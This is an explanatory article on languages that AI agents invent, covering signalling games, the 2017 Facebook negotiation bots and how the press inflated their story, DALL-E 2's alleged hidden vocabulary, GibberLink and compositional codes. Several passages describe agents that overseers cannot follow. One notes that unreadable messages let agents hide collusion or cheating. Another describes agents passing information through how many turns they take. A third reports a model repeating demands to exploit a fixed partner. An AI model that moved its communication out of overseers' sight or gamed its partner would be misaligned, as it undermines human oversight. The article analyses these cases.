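# How Languages Invented by AI Systems Fail, and What the Failures Show

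## How artificial agents learn to communicate

Emergent communication is communication that artificial agents develop through learning or interaction, without anyone giving them the meanings of their messages. An agent is a program that takes in input and chooses actions. It may be a small neural network with ten symbols or a large language model that writes English. Researchers give two or more agents a task in which each lacks information another has, provide a channel for messages, and reward the agents when they succeed. The agents often learn to use the channel, and people often cannot understand the messages. The best-known case is a pair of negotiation bots that Facebook researchers trained in 2017.

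### The signalling game

Most of this research descends from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to explain how words can have their meanings by convention when nobody met to agree on them. Such a meeting would already have needed a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates this difficulty with remarks by Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine.

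In the game, a speaker observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a listener, who cannot observe the state and acts on the signal. *Convention for One* (O'Connor, 2026) sets out the smallest version, with two states, two signals and two acts. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the states are rain and sun, the signals are *a* and *b*, and the listener either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. The players succeed every time if *a* goes with rain and *b* with sun, or if *b* goes with rain and *a* with sun. Nothing in the signals favours one code over the other, but both players must use the same one. Lewis called each of these perfect arrangements a signalling system. The pairing of a signal with a meaning is a convention, because it holds only as long as both players keep to it.

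The players can also settle into a pattern in which no information passes, even though both would benefit from communicating. Suppose it rains nine days in ten. A listener who always takes the umbrella is right 90% of the time whatever the speaker sends, and a speaker facing such a listener gains nothing by sending informative signals. Neither can do better by changing alone. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) examines when populations can end up in one, using replicator dynamics, a model of evolution that also describes a limiting case of learning from reward. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends in a signalling system. This is no longer true if one state is more likely than the other, or if there are three states instead of two.

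Lewis assumed that the players choose their signals rationally. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the players no longer have to understand the game. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the learning using urns and balls. The speaker has an urn for each state, with balls that stand for signals, and the listener has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind, and a player moves by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn and putting it back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to that urn, and after a failure the urns stay the same.

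Suppose that on the first day it rains, the speaker draws *a* and the listener, by chance, takes the umbrella. On the next rainy day the speaker sends *a* with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the listener responds to *a* by taking the umbrella with probability 2/3. The chance of success in rain has risen from 1/2 to 11/18. In sunshine it has fallen to 5/12, because the listener now tends to respond to *a* with the umbrella on sunny days too. But *b* still succeeds half the time in sunshine, while *a* succeeds only a third of the time, so the speaker's urn for sun tends to gain more *b* balls than *a* balls. The first chance success has made the pair favor one of the two codes, and later rewards tend to strengthen that preference. If the first success had come with *b*, the pair would have favored the other code.

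### The neural version

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) adapts this game to neural networks and photographs. The experiment used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 photographs of each. In every round, both networks receive two photographs showing different concepts. The speaker's input also identifies the target, and the speaker sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols are numbers with no preassigned meaning. The listener receives the symbol and picks a photograph. It receives the photographs in random order, so a symbol for "the left one" would be useless. If the listener picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1; otherwise both get 0. Researchers call this kind of signalling game a referential game.

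After 50,000 training games, every pair of networks succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games. One speaker design used up to 58 of its 100 symbols. A more generic design used only two, even with 100 available, and still reached 99%. Two symbols are enough when the listener only has to choose between two pictures. A person would probably have named the animal or the tool, but doing so would not have increased the networks' reward.

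Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that trains a system from a score for success or failure, without examples of correct behaviour. Lazaridou and colleagues used a rule called Reinforce, which does roughly what the urns do. The speaker network turns its input into a probability for each symbol, and the program draws one symbol according to those probabilities. Once the listener has chosen, the rule adjusts the speaker's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour:

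change in weights ∝ *R* × ∇ log *p*(*m* | *x*)

Here *x* is what the speaker saw, *m* is the symbol it sent, and *R* is the reward. The gradient term (∇ log *p*) gives the direction to move the weights to make *m* more likely when the input is *x*. A reward of 1 makes that symbol more probable for *x* and the other symbols less probable. Under this basic rule, a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers often subtract an average reward from *R* so that a failure makes the symbol sent less probable. The listener learns by the same rule, with its choice of picture in place of the symbol. Unlike an urn, a network also applies what it has learned to similar inputs, so a reward earned on one photograph of a cat changes its response to other cats.

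The task reward gives the agents little information about how to communicate. Nobody shows the speaker a correct message, and the score does not distinguish a bad message from a good one that the listener misread. Both networks are also changing at the same time, so a symbol that worked a thousand games ago may fail now.

Learning also depends on the kind of message agents exchange. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) points out that agents exchanging continuous vectors (lists of real numbers) effectively form one large network, because the training signal can flow from the listener back into the speaker. Discrete symbols block that flow, so each agent has to treat the other as part of its environment, with no access to its internal states, much as people do.

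### Self-play

In self-play, learning agents interact with each other or with copies of themselves, without people. This lets researchers run huge numbers of games easily. Self-play had already produced striking results in board games, and Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, cite DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero as a precedent. But while the rules of chess determine who wins regardless of who is playing, the right message in a signalling game is whatever the current partner will understand, so practice fits the partners to each other and possibly to nobody else. Lazaridou and Baroni complain that most studies test agents with the same partners they trained with, which makes it hard to tell whether the agents have learned a general skill at communicating or have only become used to each other.

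In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents that could communicate with each other but not with copies of themselves. The researchers placed each pair on a five-by-five grid, where each agent could observe only its immediate surroundings. In one game, the grid holds two items, each agent can observe the value of only one, and both agents must pick up the more valuable item at the same moment. They can send one of four messages at each step. Trained pairs succeeded more than 95% of the time, but when the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, the two failed. Each agent had learned to send one code and understand another, its partner's, and nothing in the training had required the two codes to match. To address this, the researchers trained larger groups and included rounds in which an agent plays with itself (they use the term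 "self-play" only for those rounds).

### Three starting points

All the agents described so far begin with random weights and meaningless symbols, so any meaning their messages acquire comes from playing the game.

Other researchers start with a model trained on human text and train it further on a task reward. The Facebook negotiation bots were trained this way. The model's language is readable at first, but the reward then changes its weights whether or not the language stays readable. Lazaridou and Baroni call the resulting drift away from human language the main challenge in combining the two kinds of training.

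A language model can also develop new usages while its weights stay fixed. Earlier messages remain in the text it processes before writing each new one, so an abbreviation that worked in one round is available in the next. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and Hale Sirin describe an example in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). In one scenario on their platform, GlossoGen, an agent beside a sick alien has to report symptoms to a distant doctor and carry out the doctor's instructions, and the patient gets worse the longer they take to communicate. The agents begin in ordinary language, and repeating the task under time pressure gives them a reason to shorten it. Deleting the transcript erases any code they develop this way, unless they have kept notes or taught it to others.

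O'Connor offers a human parallel in a forgetful man who starts writing "CER" for cereal in his shopping lists. His shorthand is arbitrary and private, but it builds on English, so someone who knows English has a fair chance of guessing it. Names invented by language models may not be as easy to guess. Price and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, report that when agents had to label objects with no distinguishing features, independent populations settled on different names. The names were arbitrary in Lewis's sense, even though the agents already had a language.

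### Why researchers build such systems

Simulations of language evolution are older than deep learning, but the early ones mostly used simple, hand-crafted agents. Boldt and Mortensen date the use of deep reinforcement learning for discrete communication to a handful of papers from 2016 and 2017. *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications, and in May 2026 Harvard's Kempner Institute held a workshop on *Invented, Constructed, and Emergent Languages in Multi-agent AI Systems*. In *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang Jiaxin (2026) described a recent system from researchers in Brussels and Namur. Its agents built shared vocabularies from scratch on 37 datasets, which ranged from the chemistry of wines to NASA's records of planets around other stars. People can interpret these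 vocabularies because each word corresponds to a prototype that they can trace back to the underlying sensor data.

Some researchers in this field want to know how human language could have arisen. They treat the languages that agents invent as evidence, and one unlike human language can be as informative as one that resembles it. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) describes agents that developed a code with separate symbols for places, actions and agents, and that left out words that were clear from context. This looks a good deal like human language. A code with no such structure would also have been informative, because it would have shown that the conditions of the experiment were not enough to produce a language like ours.

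Engineers who want machines to coordinate use a different test. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) judges learned messages by how well a team performs when the channel is narrow and loses data, as it might between robots, and not by whether people can read them. *When LLMs Develop Languages*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has language models invent compact notations for reasoning to save computation. It does not count an unreadable message as a failure if the answers are right.

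Researchers who want agents that can talk to people count a language that people can't understand as a failure. Lazaridou and colleagues had this aim from the start, asking how to design games that yield a language portable to new partners, "in particular humans". Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, divides the literature into machine-centred work on artificial languages and human-centred work that uses a natural language such as English. The same transcript can count as a success in one kind of work and a failure in the other, and much of the confusion about "failed" AI languages comes from ignoring which aim the experimenters had.

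### Four things called failure

Agents can communicate successfully in a code that people cannot read. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a game in which one agent asks about an object's attributes, such as its colour and shape, and another answers. The agents reached near-perfect accuracy. But with a large enough vocabulary, the answering agent could ignore the questions and give every object its own symbol, with no word for "blue" or "square". This code works for the two agents, but it becomes a problem when a person needs to follow the exchange. Stengel-Eskin, Kirby and Sirin point out that overseers cannot detect collusion or cheating in messages they do not understand, and that a human cannot take over from an agent halfway through a job.

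Language drift occurs when an agent's messages move away from the human language it was first trained on. Agents that invent their code from random symbols cannot drift, since they did not start with a human language. Drift is harder to notice than a code made of numbers because the text may still look like English. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents whose sentences stayed fluent and grammatical, although nothing prevented the agents from using "dogs" to refer to cats.

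Messages can also be empty. The agents keep sending symbols and may score well, but the messages have no effect, as with the listener who takes the umbrella every day. In some experiments, the agents have passed information another way. Lazaridou and Baroni cite agents that informed each other through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what they wrote. Such messages have no meaning to translate, so researchers need to test whether messages matter before trying to translate them.

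The last kind of failure is in how journalists report the research. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is a typical headline. "Secret" suggests that the agents were hiding something, and "baffled" suggests that people tried and failed to understand the messages. An experiment might support either claim, but it would have to show more than an unfamiliar code. The speakers that used only two symbols were not hiding anything, since their reward depended on which photograph the listener chose and no outside reader took part in the game.

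## The Facebook negotiation bots and other reported secret languages

In June 2017, five researchers from Facebook and Georgia Tech published a method for training AI agents to bargain in English. They mentioned in passing that some agents had drifted away from English during training. Six weeks later, news outlets in Britain, Australia and India reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language.

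### The bargaining task

In *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divided a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private point values for the items, and the whole pool was worth 10 points to each player. Every item was worth something to at least one player, and some were worth something to both, so they could not both score 10. The players sent messages until one of them declared a deal. Each then separately entered the split it thought they had agreed on. Both scored zero if the entries conflicted or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

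In one game the pool was a book, a hat and three balls. A person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2, while the bot valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The bot offered the balls in exchange for the book and the hat. The person refused and asked for the book, but the bot held out and got both, scoring 10 points to the person's 6. Unlike the players in Lewis's signalling game, the person and the bot have partly opposed interests, and each can gain by misleading the other about what it wants. They still have to enter matching splits, so they need a way to agree on who gets what.

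The researchers collected examples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score, and gathered 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. They set aside 252 of the combinations for testing. Human pairs reached a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6 points per person.

### Training and results

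In the first stage of training, a neural network learned to imitate the human dialogues through supervised learning, which means learning from examples. Given the items and one player's values, it learned to predict each next word of a dialogue, and also to predict the final split. The resulting model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

In the second stage, a copy of the model negotiated with another model, and the researchers adjusted its weights according to its score. They used the Reinforce rule, treating every word as an action. The credit for the word at position *t* in a dialogue of length *T* was

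*R* = 0.95^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − *μ*)

where *r* is the agent's score in that dialogue and *μ* its average score so far. If an agent that usually scores 5 gets 8, the last word of the dialogue receives a credit of 3, and a word 20 places earlier receives about 1.1. Every word the agent wrote in that dialogue gets some credit, whether or not it helped, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the words form a sentence.

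The researchers also tried a planning method they called rollouts. Before each turn, the model drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best expected score. The table gives the average scores, with the model's score first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Model | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
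|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning helped a lot against the imitation model but much less against people. On its own, it lowered the average score against people from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The model with both methods outscored its human partners, but more than two in five of those negotiations failed. Lewis and colleagues found that these models tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model would eventually give in, whereas people often walked away, even though they lost their points by doing so. Batra, one of the five researchers, said in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* that practice against a simulated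 opponent is only as good as the simulation.

All the bots in the table wrote English, and few of the people who bargained with them seemed to realise they were dealing with machines.

### The divergence and the two remedies

The unreadable messages came from an earlier variant in which both models learned at once. Lewis and colleagues say they abandoned it because "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". They give no transcript or scores for the diverged agents, and no measure of how far the language had moved.

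Their first remedy was to train only one of the two agents. The other stayed a fixed copy of the imitation model, so it kept responding to "I want the hat" more or less as the people in the data had. If the learner had begun using "hat" in some private way, its partner would not have learned the new usage. Their second remedy was to make one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four updates from the score, which pushed the model's word probabilities back towards those of people.

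The remedies did not remove the drift completely. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step when it predicts human text. Lower perplexity means a closer match to how people write. Perplexity rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. They note that the rise may partly reflect different decisions about what to ask for rather than worse English.

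Two of the researchers, Yarats and Lewis, soon tried a more drastic change in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017). They attribute the problem to using the same weights to decide what the agent offers and how it words the offer, so that rewarding a shrewd offer also changes the wording. Their new model first picks one of 50 internal codes, each representing a kind of effect on the negotiation, and a separate part of the network turns the code into a sentence. During reinforcement learning, they trained only the part that picks the code. They report that rewards went up and the language stayed human-like.

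### Did the repetitions mean anything?

The famous transcript appeared in The Atlantic on 20 June 2017, not in the paper. The article, by Adrienne LaFrance, is still available in full on Nextgov as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). The bot labelled Bob opens with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The bot labelled Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeating to the end of the line. Ten more lines follow in the same style.

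In the popular reading, the repetitions stood for numbers. This seems to go back to a remark that Batra made to the magazine Fast Co. Design, which the fact-checking site Snopes quotes at length. As a made-up example of how a shorthand might work, Batra described a speaker who repeats the word "the" five times to ask for five of an item. The word "the" does not occur in the transcript. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* then applied the idea to Bob's lines, translated them as "I'll have three and you have everything else", and credited the interpretation to the researchers. Snopes took Batra's example to show that the bots' inventions were easy to decipher. Nearly nine years later, Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) gave the same translation as fact, though it otherwise corrects the record.

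The transcript gives this reading little support. Four of Alice's six lines contain "zero" or "0", and each of these repeats "to me" eight times before breaking off after one more "to". The other two contain "a ball" and repeat "to me" seven times. If the pools were the size described in the paper, eight is more than the total number of items. Alice's lines also already contain a quantity in ordinary English. Bob's lines are a better candidate, since the number of times "i" appears in them varies from one to five. Checking whether that number meant anything would require knowing what was in the pool, what Bob valued and how the items were finally divided, and the published transcript doesn't include any of this.

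A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a successful deal. That is the best evidence that the strings carried information, and it is weak. Players choosing at random would rarely agree, since two books, a hat and three balls can be divided between two players in 24 ways. But two agents trained together could fall into a habit, such as Bob always taking the hats and the balls, and then they would agree every time whatever they wrote. Someone could check for this by altering the messages and seeing whether the deals changed, but neither the paper nor Facebook's blog post reports such a test.

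Repetition can also raise a model's score without encoding a number. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained a similar model on the same task, with a fixed simulated partner and the same mixture of four score updates to one imitation update. Its average reward rose from 3.75 to 7.61. They found that it won by repeating its demand for "hat" and "ball" until the simulated partner agreed. The model used 109 different responses across the test scenarios before reinforcement learning and five afterwards. Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, a much larger increase than Lewis and colleagues had seen, even though both of their remedies were in place.

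This gives a second explanation for a bot that keeps repeating itself, and it fits the habit Lewis and colleagues noticed in their own English-speaking models. It does not settle what happened in 2017, because the diverged Facebook agents were both learning and Zhao's simulated partner was not. Modern language models can also become repetitive on this kind of task. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports that self-play on a modified version of the game made the dialogues less diverse and did not appear to teach negotiation tactics.

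A third possibility is that the strings were mostly meaningless. The linguist Mark Liberman compared them to what Google Translate produced at the time from nonsense input, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, written the day the transcript appeared. Asked whether the bots had something like a new human language, he answered "probably not", but added that there was too little information to tell. Mike Lewis, however, told Snopes that the bots had a simple language "in some sense", one that was hard for people to follow. He had seen far more of the agents' output than anyone outside Facebook, so his view deserves some weight. But the public evidence does not establish that the strings meant anything, let alone what they meant.

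### How a training choice became a shutdown

The Indian fact-checking site BOOM reconstructed most of the chronology. Facebook published its blog post on 14 June 2017, and journalists picked up its statement that when both agents learned, they "developed their own language for negotiating". By 16 June, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) had relayed LaFrance's first article about the "buried line" in the report. The early coverage was excited but mostly accurate. LaFrance wrote that the researchers had adjusted the model because they wanted bots that could talk to people. Lewis, whom Pacific Standard misnames Lee, explained that the bots had "no particular reason" to keep to human language after the imitation stage.

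On 14 July Fast Co. Design ran an article headlined "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" It too reported that Facebook had decided to make the bots use plain English. The next day, by BOOM's dating, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation, and on 24 and 25 July he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued about it in public. Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that the chatbot story spread widely in the same month.

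The retellings then became more dramatic, without any new reporting from the laboratory. Digital Journal put "shut down" in its headline. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* cited Digital Journal and added that the gibberish had "spooked" the researchers. BOOM traced another line of copying from the website Inquisitr on 29 July to Tech Times on 30 July, and then to the Indian news agency IANS, which supplied much of the Indian press. On 1 August the story reached the Sun, the Mirror, the Independent and the Telegraph in Britain, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). An Australian television programme called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines including "Facebook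 engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language".

Batra responded on 31 July in a Facebook post, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He objected that journalists had confused changing the parameters of an experiment with unplugging an AI. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* carried his reply but still called the episode a malfunction in its headline. The report came from IANS, the agency that had also spread the shutdown story. Lewis gave the fullest account to Snopes, saying, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal. When they noticed that the agents were not using English as people do, they stopped those runs and trained later versions to keep to English.

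The researchers did stop some training runs because they were producing useless bots, which is routine in machine learning. They had done so before they published anything, since the paper and the blog post of June already describe both remedies. At the end of July, newspapers reported this design decision as an emergency, about six weeks after it had been made public.

Some of the debunking was inaccurate too. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) rightly dismissed the panic but explained the gibberish as a "software bug" that the team had found and fixed. According to Lewis, nothing had malfunctioned, because the training rewarded good deals but not good English. The Register also quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, who put part of the blame on corporate laboratories for promoting their results so aggressively. Facebook's talk of agents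 with "their own language" is a fair example.

### Google Translate, DALL-E 2 and GibberLink

The Facebook agents at least exchanged messages, and training changed how they wrote them. Other stories about secret languages involve quite different things. Asking who is speaking, who understands, and what the system learned makes them easier to tell apart.

In November 2016, Google researchers described a single translation network that they had trained on several pairs of languages. After learning to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, it could also translate between Japanese and Korean, although it had seen no examples of that pair. The researchers found that the lists of numbers the network computes while translating were often similar for sentences with the same meaning, whichever language they were in. They took this as a sign of an "interlingua", a representation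 shared between languages. Digital Journal reported that the AI had "silently written its own language".

The network did learn this representation, which was an interesting result, but no second agent was involved. One part of the network computed the numbers and another part used them, as happens in every neural network, and the output was ordinary Korean. Calling the numbers a language is a metaphor, and they were "secret" only in the sense that nobody had designed them by hand.

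DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, was bad at spelling. When a user asked for a picture of two farmers talking, with subtitles, the subtitles came out as invented words. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used such words as prompts and found that some gave consistent results. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to produce birds, and a longer string "sometimes" produced bugs. They wrote that the system "seems to have a hidden vocabulary" and considered this a security problem, because a prompt that looks meaningless to a person could still produce a particular kind of image.

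Critics replied within days. Benjamin Hilton tried the strings in other prompts and reported that adding a few words often changed the pictures to something unrelated. He thought chance was a more likely explanation than a language. Others noticed that "Apoploe" resembles the scientific names of bird families, such as Apodidae (the swifts) and Ploceidae (the weavers). The model breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, so it may have been responding to pieces of real names. That would explain the birds without a hidden vocabulary, but the security concern would remain.

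Even ordinary words do not work in DALL-E 2 quite as they do in a human language. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) showed that the model could draw both senses of an ambiguous noun in one picture, or let one word affect two different objects. A fixed dictionary of invented words would be surprising in a system that does not limit real words to one role at a time. People typed the prompts and the model drew pictures, so it had no partner to share a convention with, and nothing in its training rewarded it for devising one.

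GibberLink is the simplest of the three. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built it at a London hackathon in February 2025, and their demonstration video spread widely. In the video, an AI agent telephones a hotel about a wedding booking, and another AI agent answers. Once they establish that they are both AIs, they switch from speech to rapid beeps, as the developers had instructed them to do. The beeps come from GGWave, an existing open-source program that turns text into sound much as an old modem did. Anyone with the program can turn the sound back into text, and the video shows the text on the screens in English. People had designed the code in advance, and the agents learned nothing. The switch was meant to be more efficient, since two machines don't need to synthesise a voice and then transcribe it.

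### Questions to ask of the next headline

Early in 2026, journalists reported that AI agents were calling for a secret language to keep humans out, this time on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. Kahn spoke again to Batra, who felt he was watching "that same movie" again.

Readers of such a report should first ask who wrote the messages. An investigator traced two of the three most widely shared Moltbook screenshots to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. If the messages are genuine, readers should also ask what instructions the agents had, because an agent told by its user to be conspiratorial will write conspiratorial posts.

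The Facebook and Moltbook agents also differed in whether they were learning while they talked and what they were rewarded for. The Facebook agents' weights changed after each batch of practice, and they got no reward for good English. The Moltbook agents' weights were fixed, so although they could pick up ideas from one another's posts, no reward on the site was changing their language. Batra suspected that the Moltbook agents' training text included the 2017 press coverage of his own experiment, so some of what they wrote about secret languages may have come from it.

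The evidence for a reported secret language also raises three questions. The first is whether a code exists or someone only posted a proposal for one. If someone offers a translation, the second is whether they checked it against what the agents saw and did or guessed from a few lines. The third is whether anyone changed a message to see if the receiver behaved differently.

Finally, if the article says researchers were frightened or shut the system down, which researcher said so, and when? In the Facebook case, a paper that had been public since June contained the answer.

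## Why codes invented from scratch are unreadable

The Facebook bots started from English. When agents start with meaningless symbols instead, a task reward gives them no reason to invent a readable code.

### The relabelling argument

Take a speaker and a listener that communicate perfectly, and swap two of their messages. Wherever the speaker used to send message 4 it now sends message 7, and the other way round, and the listener responds to each as it used to respond to the other. Every game ends as it did before. This works for any reshuffling of the messages, however thorough. Write *S*(*x*) for the message the speaker sends about object *x*, *L*(*m*) for what the listener does on receiving message *m*, and *π* for the reshuffling. The new speaker sends *π*(*S*(*x*)), the new listener undoes *π* before acting, and the result is

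*L*(*π*⁻¹(*π*(*S*(*x*)))) = *L*(*S*(*x*))

The reward depends only on what the listener does, so a code that a person could learn in a minute gets the same reward as one with no pattern at all.

Patternless codes also far outnumber patterned ones. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes, making nine objects. Each message has two positions, and each position holds one of three symbols, making nine messages. A perfect code gives every object its own message, and there are 9! = 362,880 such codes. A few of them always use one position for colour and the other for shape. There are 2 ways to assign the positions, 3! = 6 ways to match symbols to colours and 6 ways to match symbols to shapes, which gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 codes, or one in 5,040. This share shrinks quickly as objects gain attributes and values. With three attributes of four values each, and messages with three positions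 and four possible symbols in each, the number of perfect codes has 90 digits, and only 82,944 of them use one position per attribute.

Even those 72 codes cannot be read on sight, because their symbols are still arbitrary. But a reader who suspects the pattern can work out the code from four messages. The messages for a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle introduce all the symbols, and the message for a red square shows which position is for colour. If the code has no pattern, the reader has to see eight of the nine messages to work it out.

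The count does not predict how often agents will arrive at a structured code, because they do not learn by picking codes at random. Neural networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly, which could favour some codes over others. The argument also assumes that no message is penalised more than another and that the agents practise on every object. Under these assumptions, all perfect codes receive the same reward. If agents end up with a readable one, the cause must be something else, such as the channel, the way the agents learn, or their partners.

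### Task and Talk

Kottur and colleagues changed the channel and the learners in their question-and-answer game, Task and Talk. The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The answerer sees an object, such as a green dotted square. The asker does not see it but has a task, such as finding out its colour and style. In each of two rounds, the asker sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The asker then names the two values. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar colours, styles and shapes in new ways.

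In all three versions of the game, the agents reached 100% on the objects they had trained on, but their scores on unseen objects were very different.

| Asker's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer used its two replies together as a serial number for the object. A filled red triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. The agents had no agreed serial number for new objects.

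The agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough to name each attribute and each value. The asker instead put its whole task into the first question, using *X* for style and shape, *Y* for colour and shape, and *Z* for colour and style. Its second question had no consistent meaning. The answerer then had to identify one of 16 pairs of values, and had 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of replies to do it with. It used them in such a way that no single reply had a stable meaning, and the same symbol meant different things in the first and second rounds.

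Kottur and colleagues then limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that it could not tell the first question from the second. The asker now learned to ask about one attribute at a time, and the answers kept their meanings. The symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to the colour question and triangle in reply to the shape question.

A little arithmetic shows why these limits leave so few alternatives. Two replies from four symbols give 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of colour and shape, so a perfect exchange about colour and shape has no room for information about style. In the same way, an exchange about colour and style has no room for shape. The asker needs two different questions in each exchange, because an answerer without memory gives the same reply to a repeated question. With only three question symbols, the two exchanges must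 have a question in common. The answerer cannot tell which exchange that question belongs to, so its reply can carry neither style nor shape, and only colour is left. (This assumes that the asker settles on both questions in advance.)

The experiment was small, with about 13 unseen objects and six possible tasks, which makes 78 test games. The scores in the table match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78. The last version changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

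A person with a dictionary of the last code could have predicted the right dialogue for every unseen object, but the agents failed on a quarter of the tests. Usually the asker asked the right questions and the answerer gave the wrong value, perhaps because its network had not learned to process unfamiliar combinations. Agents can therefore fail to make full use of the structure in their own code. Freeborn describes a related problem in standard signalling models, where listeners fail to interpret messages compositionally even when speakers compose them. A listener with a separate urn for each whole message learns nothing about "red circle" from learning "red square" and "blue circle". Human learners do not have this difficulty, and Freeborn constructs models in which the listener overcomes it too.

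### Coping with new objects without readable structure

Task and Talk seems to show that agents need a structured code to describe objects they have not seen before. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) tested this in much larger worlds, where objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 possible values each. The speaker sent a fixed-length message, and the listener had to reconstruct every attribute from it. The researchers held back 10% of the combinations of values for testing.

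Agents in the larger worlds described unseen combinations almost perfectly. The rank correlation between the number of objects and accuracy on new ones was 0.86. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from small worlds such as the one in Task and Talk, which has 64 objects. In a world that small, agents can get by with a scheme that fits only the cases they practised on.

But codes could describe new objects accurately without being structured. Chaabouni and colleagues used three measures of structure, including topographic similarity, which checks whether similar objects get similar messages. They found a significant correlation between any of these measures and accuracy on new objects in only four of 141 settings. On another of their measures, a code scores 1 if each position in the message depends on a single attribute. When objects had two attributes with 100 possible values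 each, codes that were more than 98% accurate on new objects scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. Codes with more of this kind of structure did nearly always work well on new objects. Of all the codes that scored above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate.

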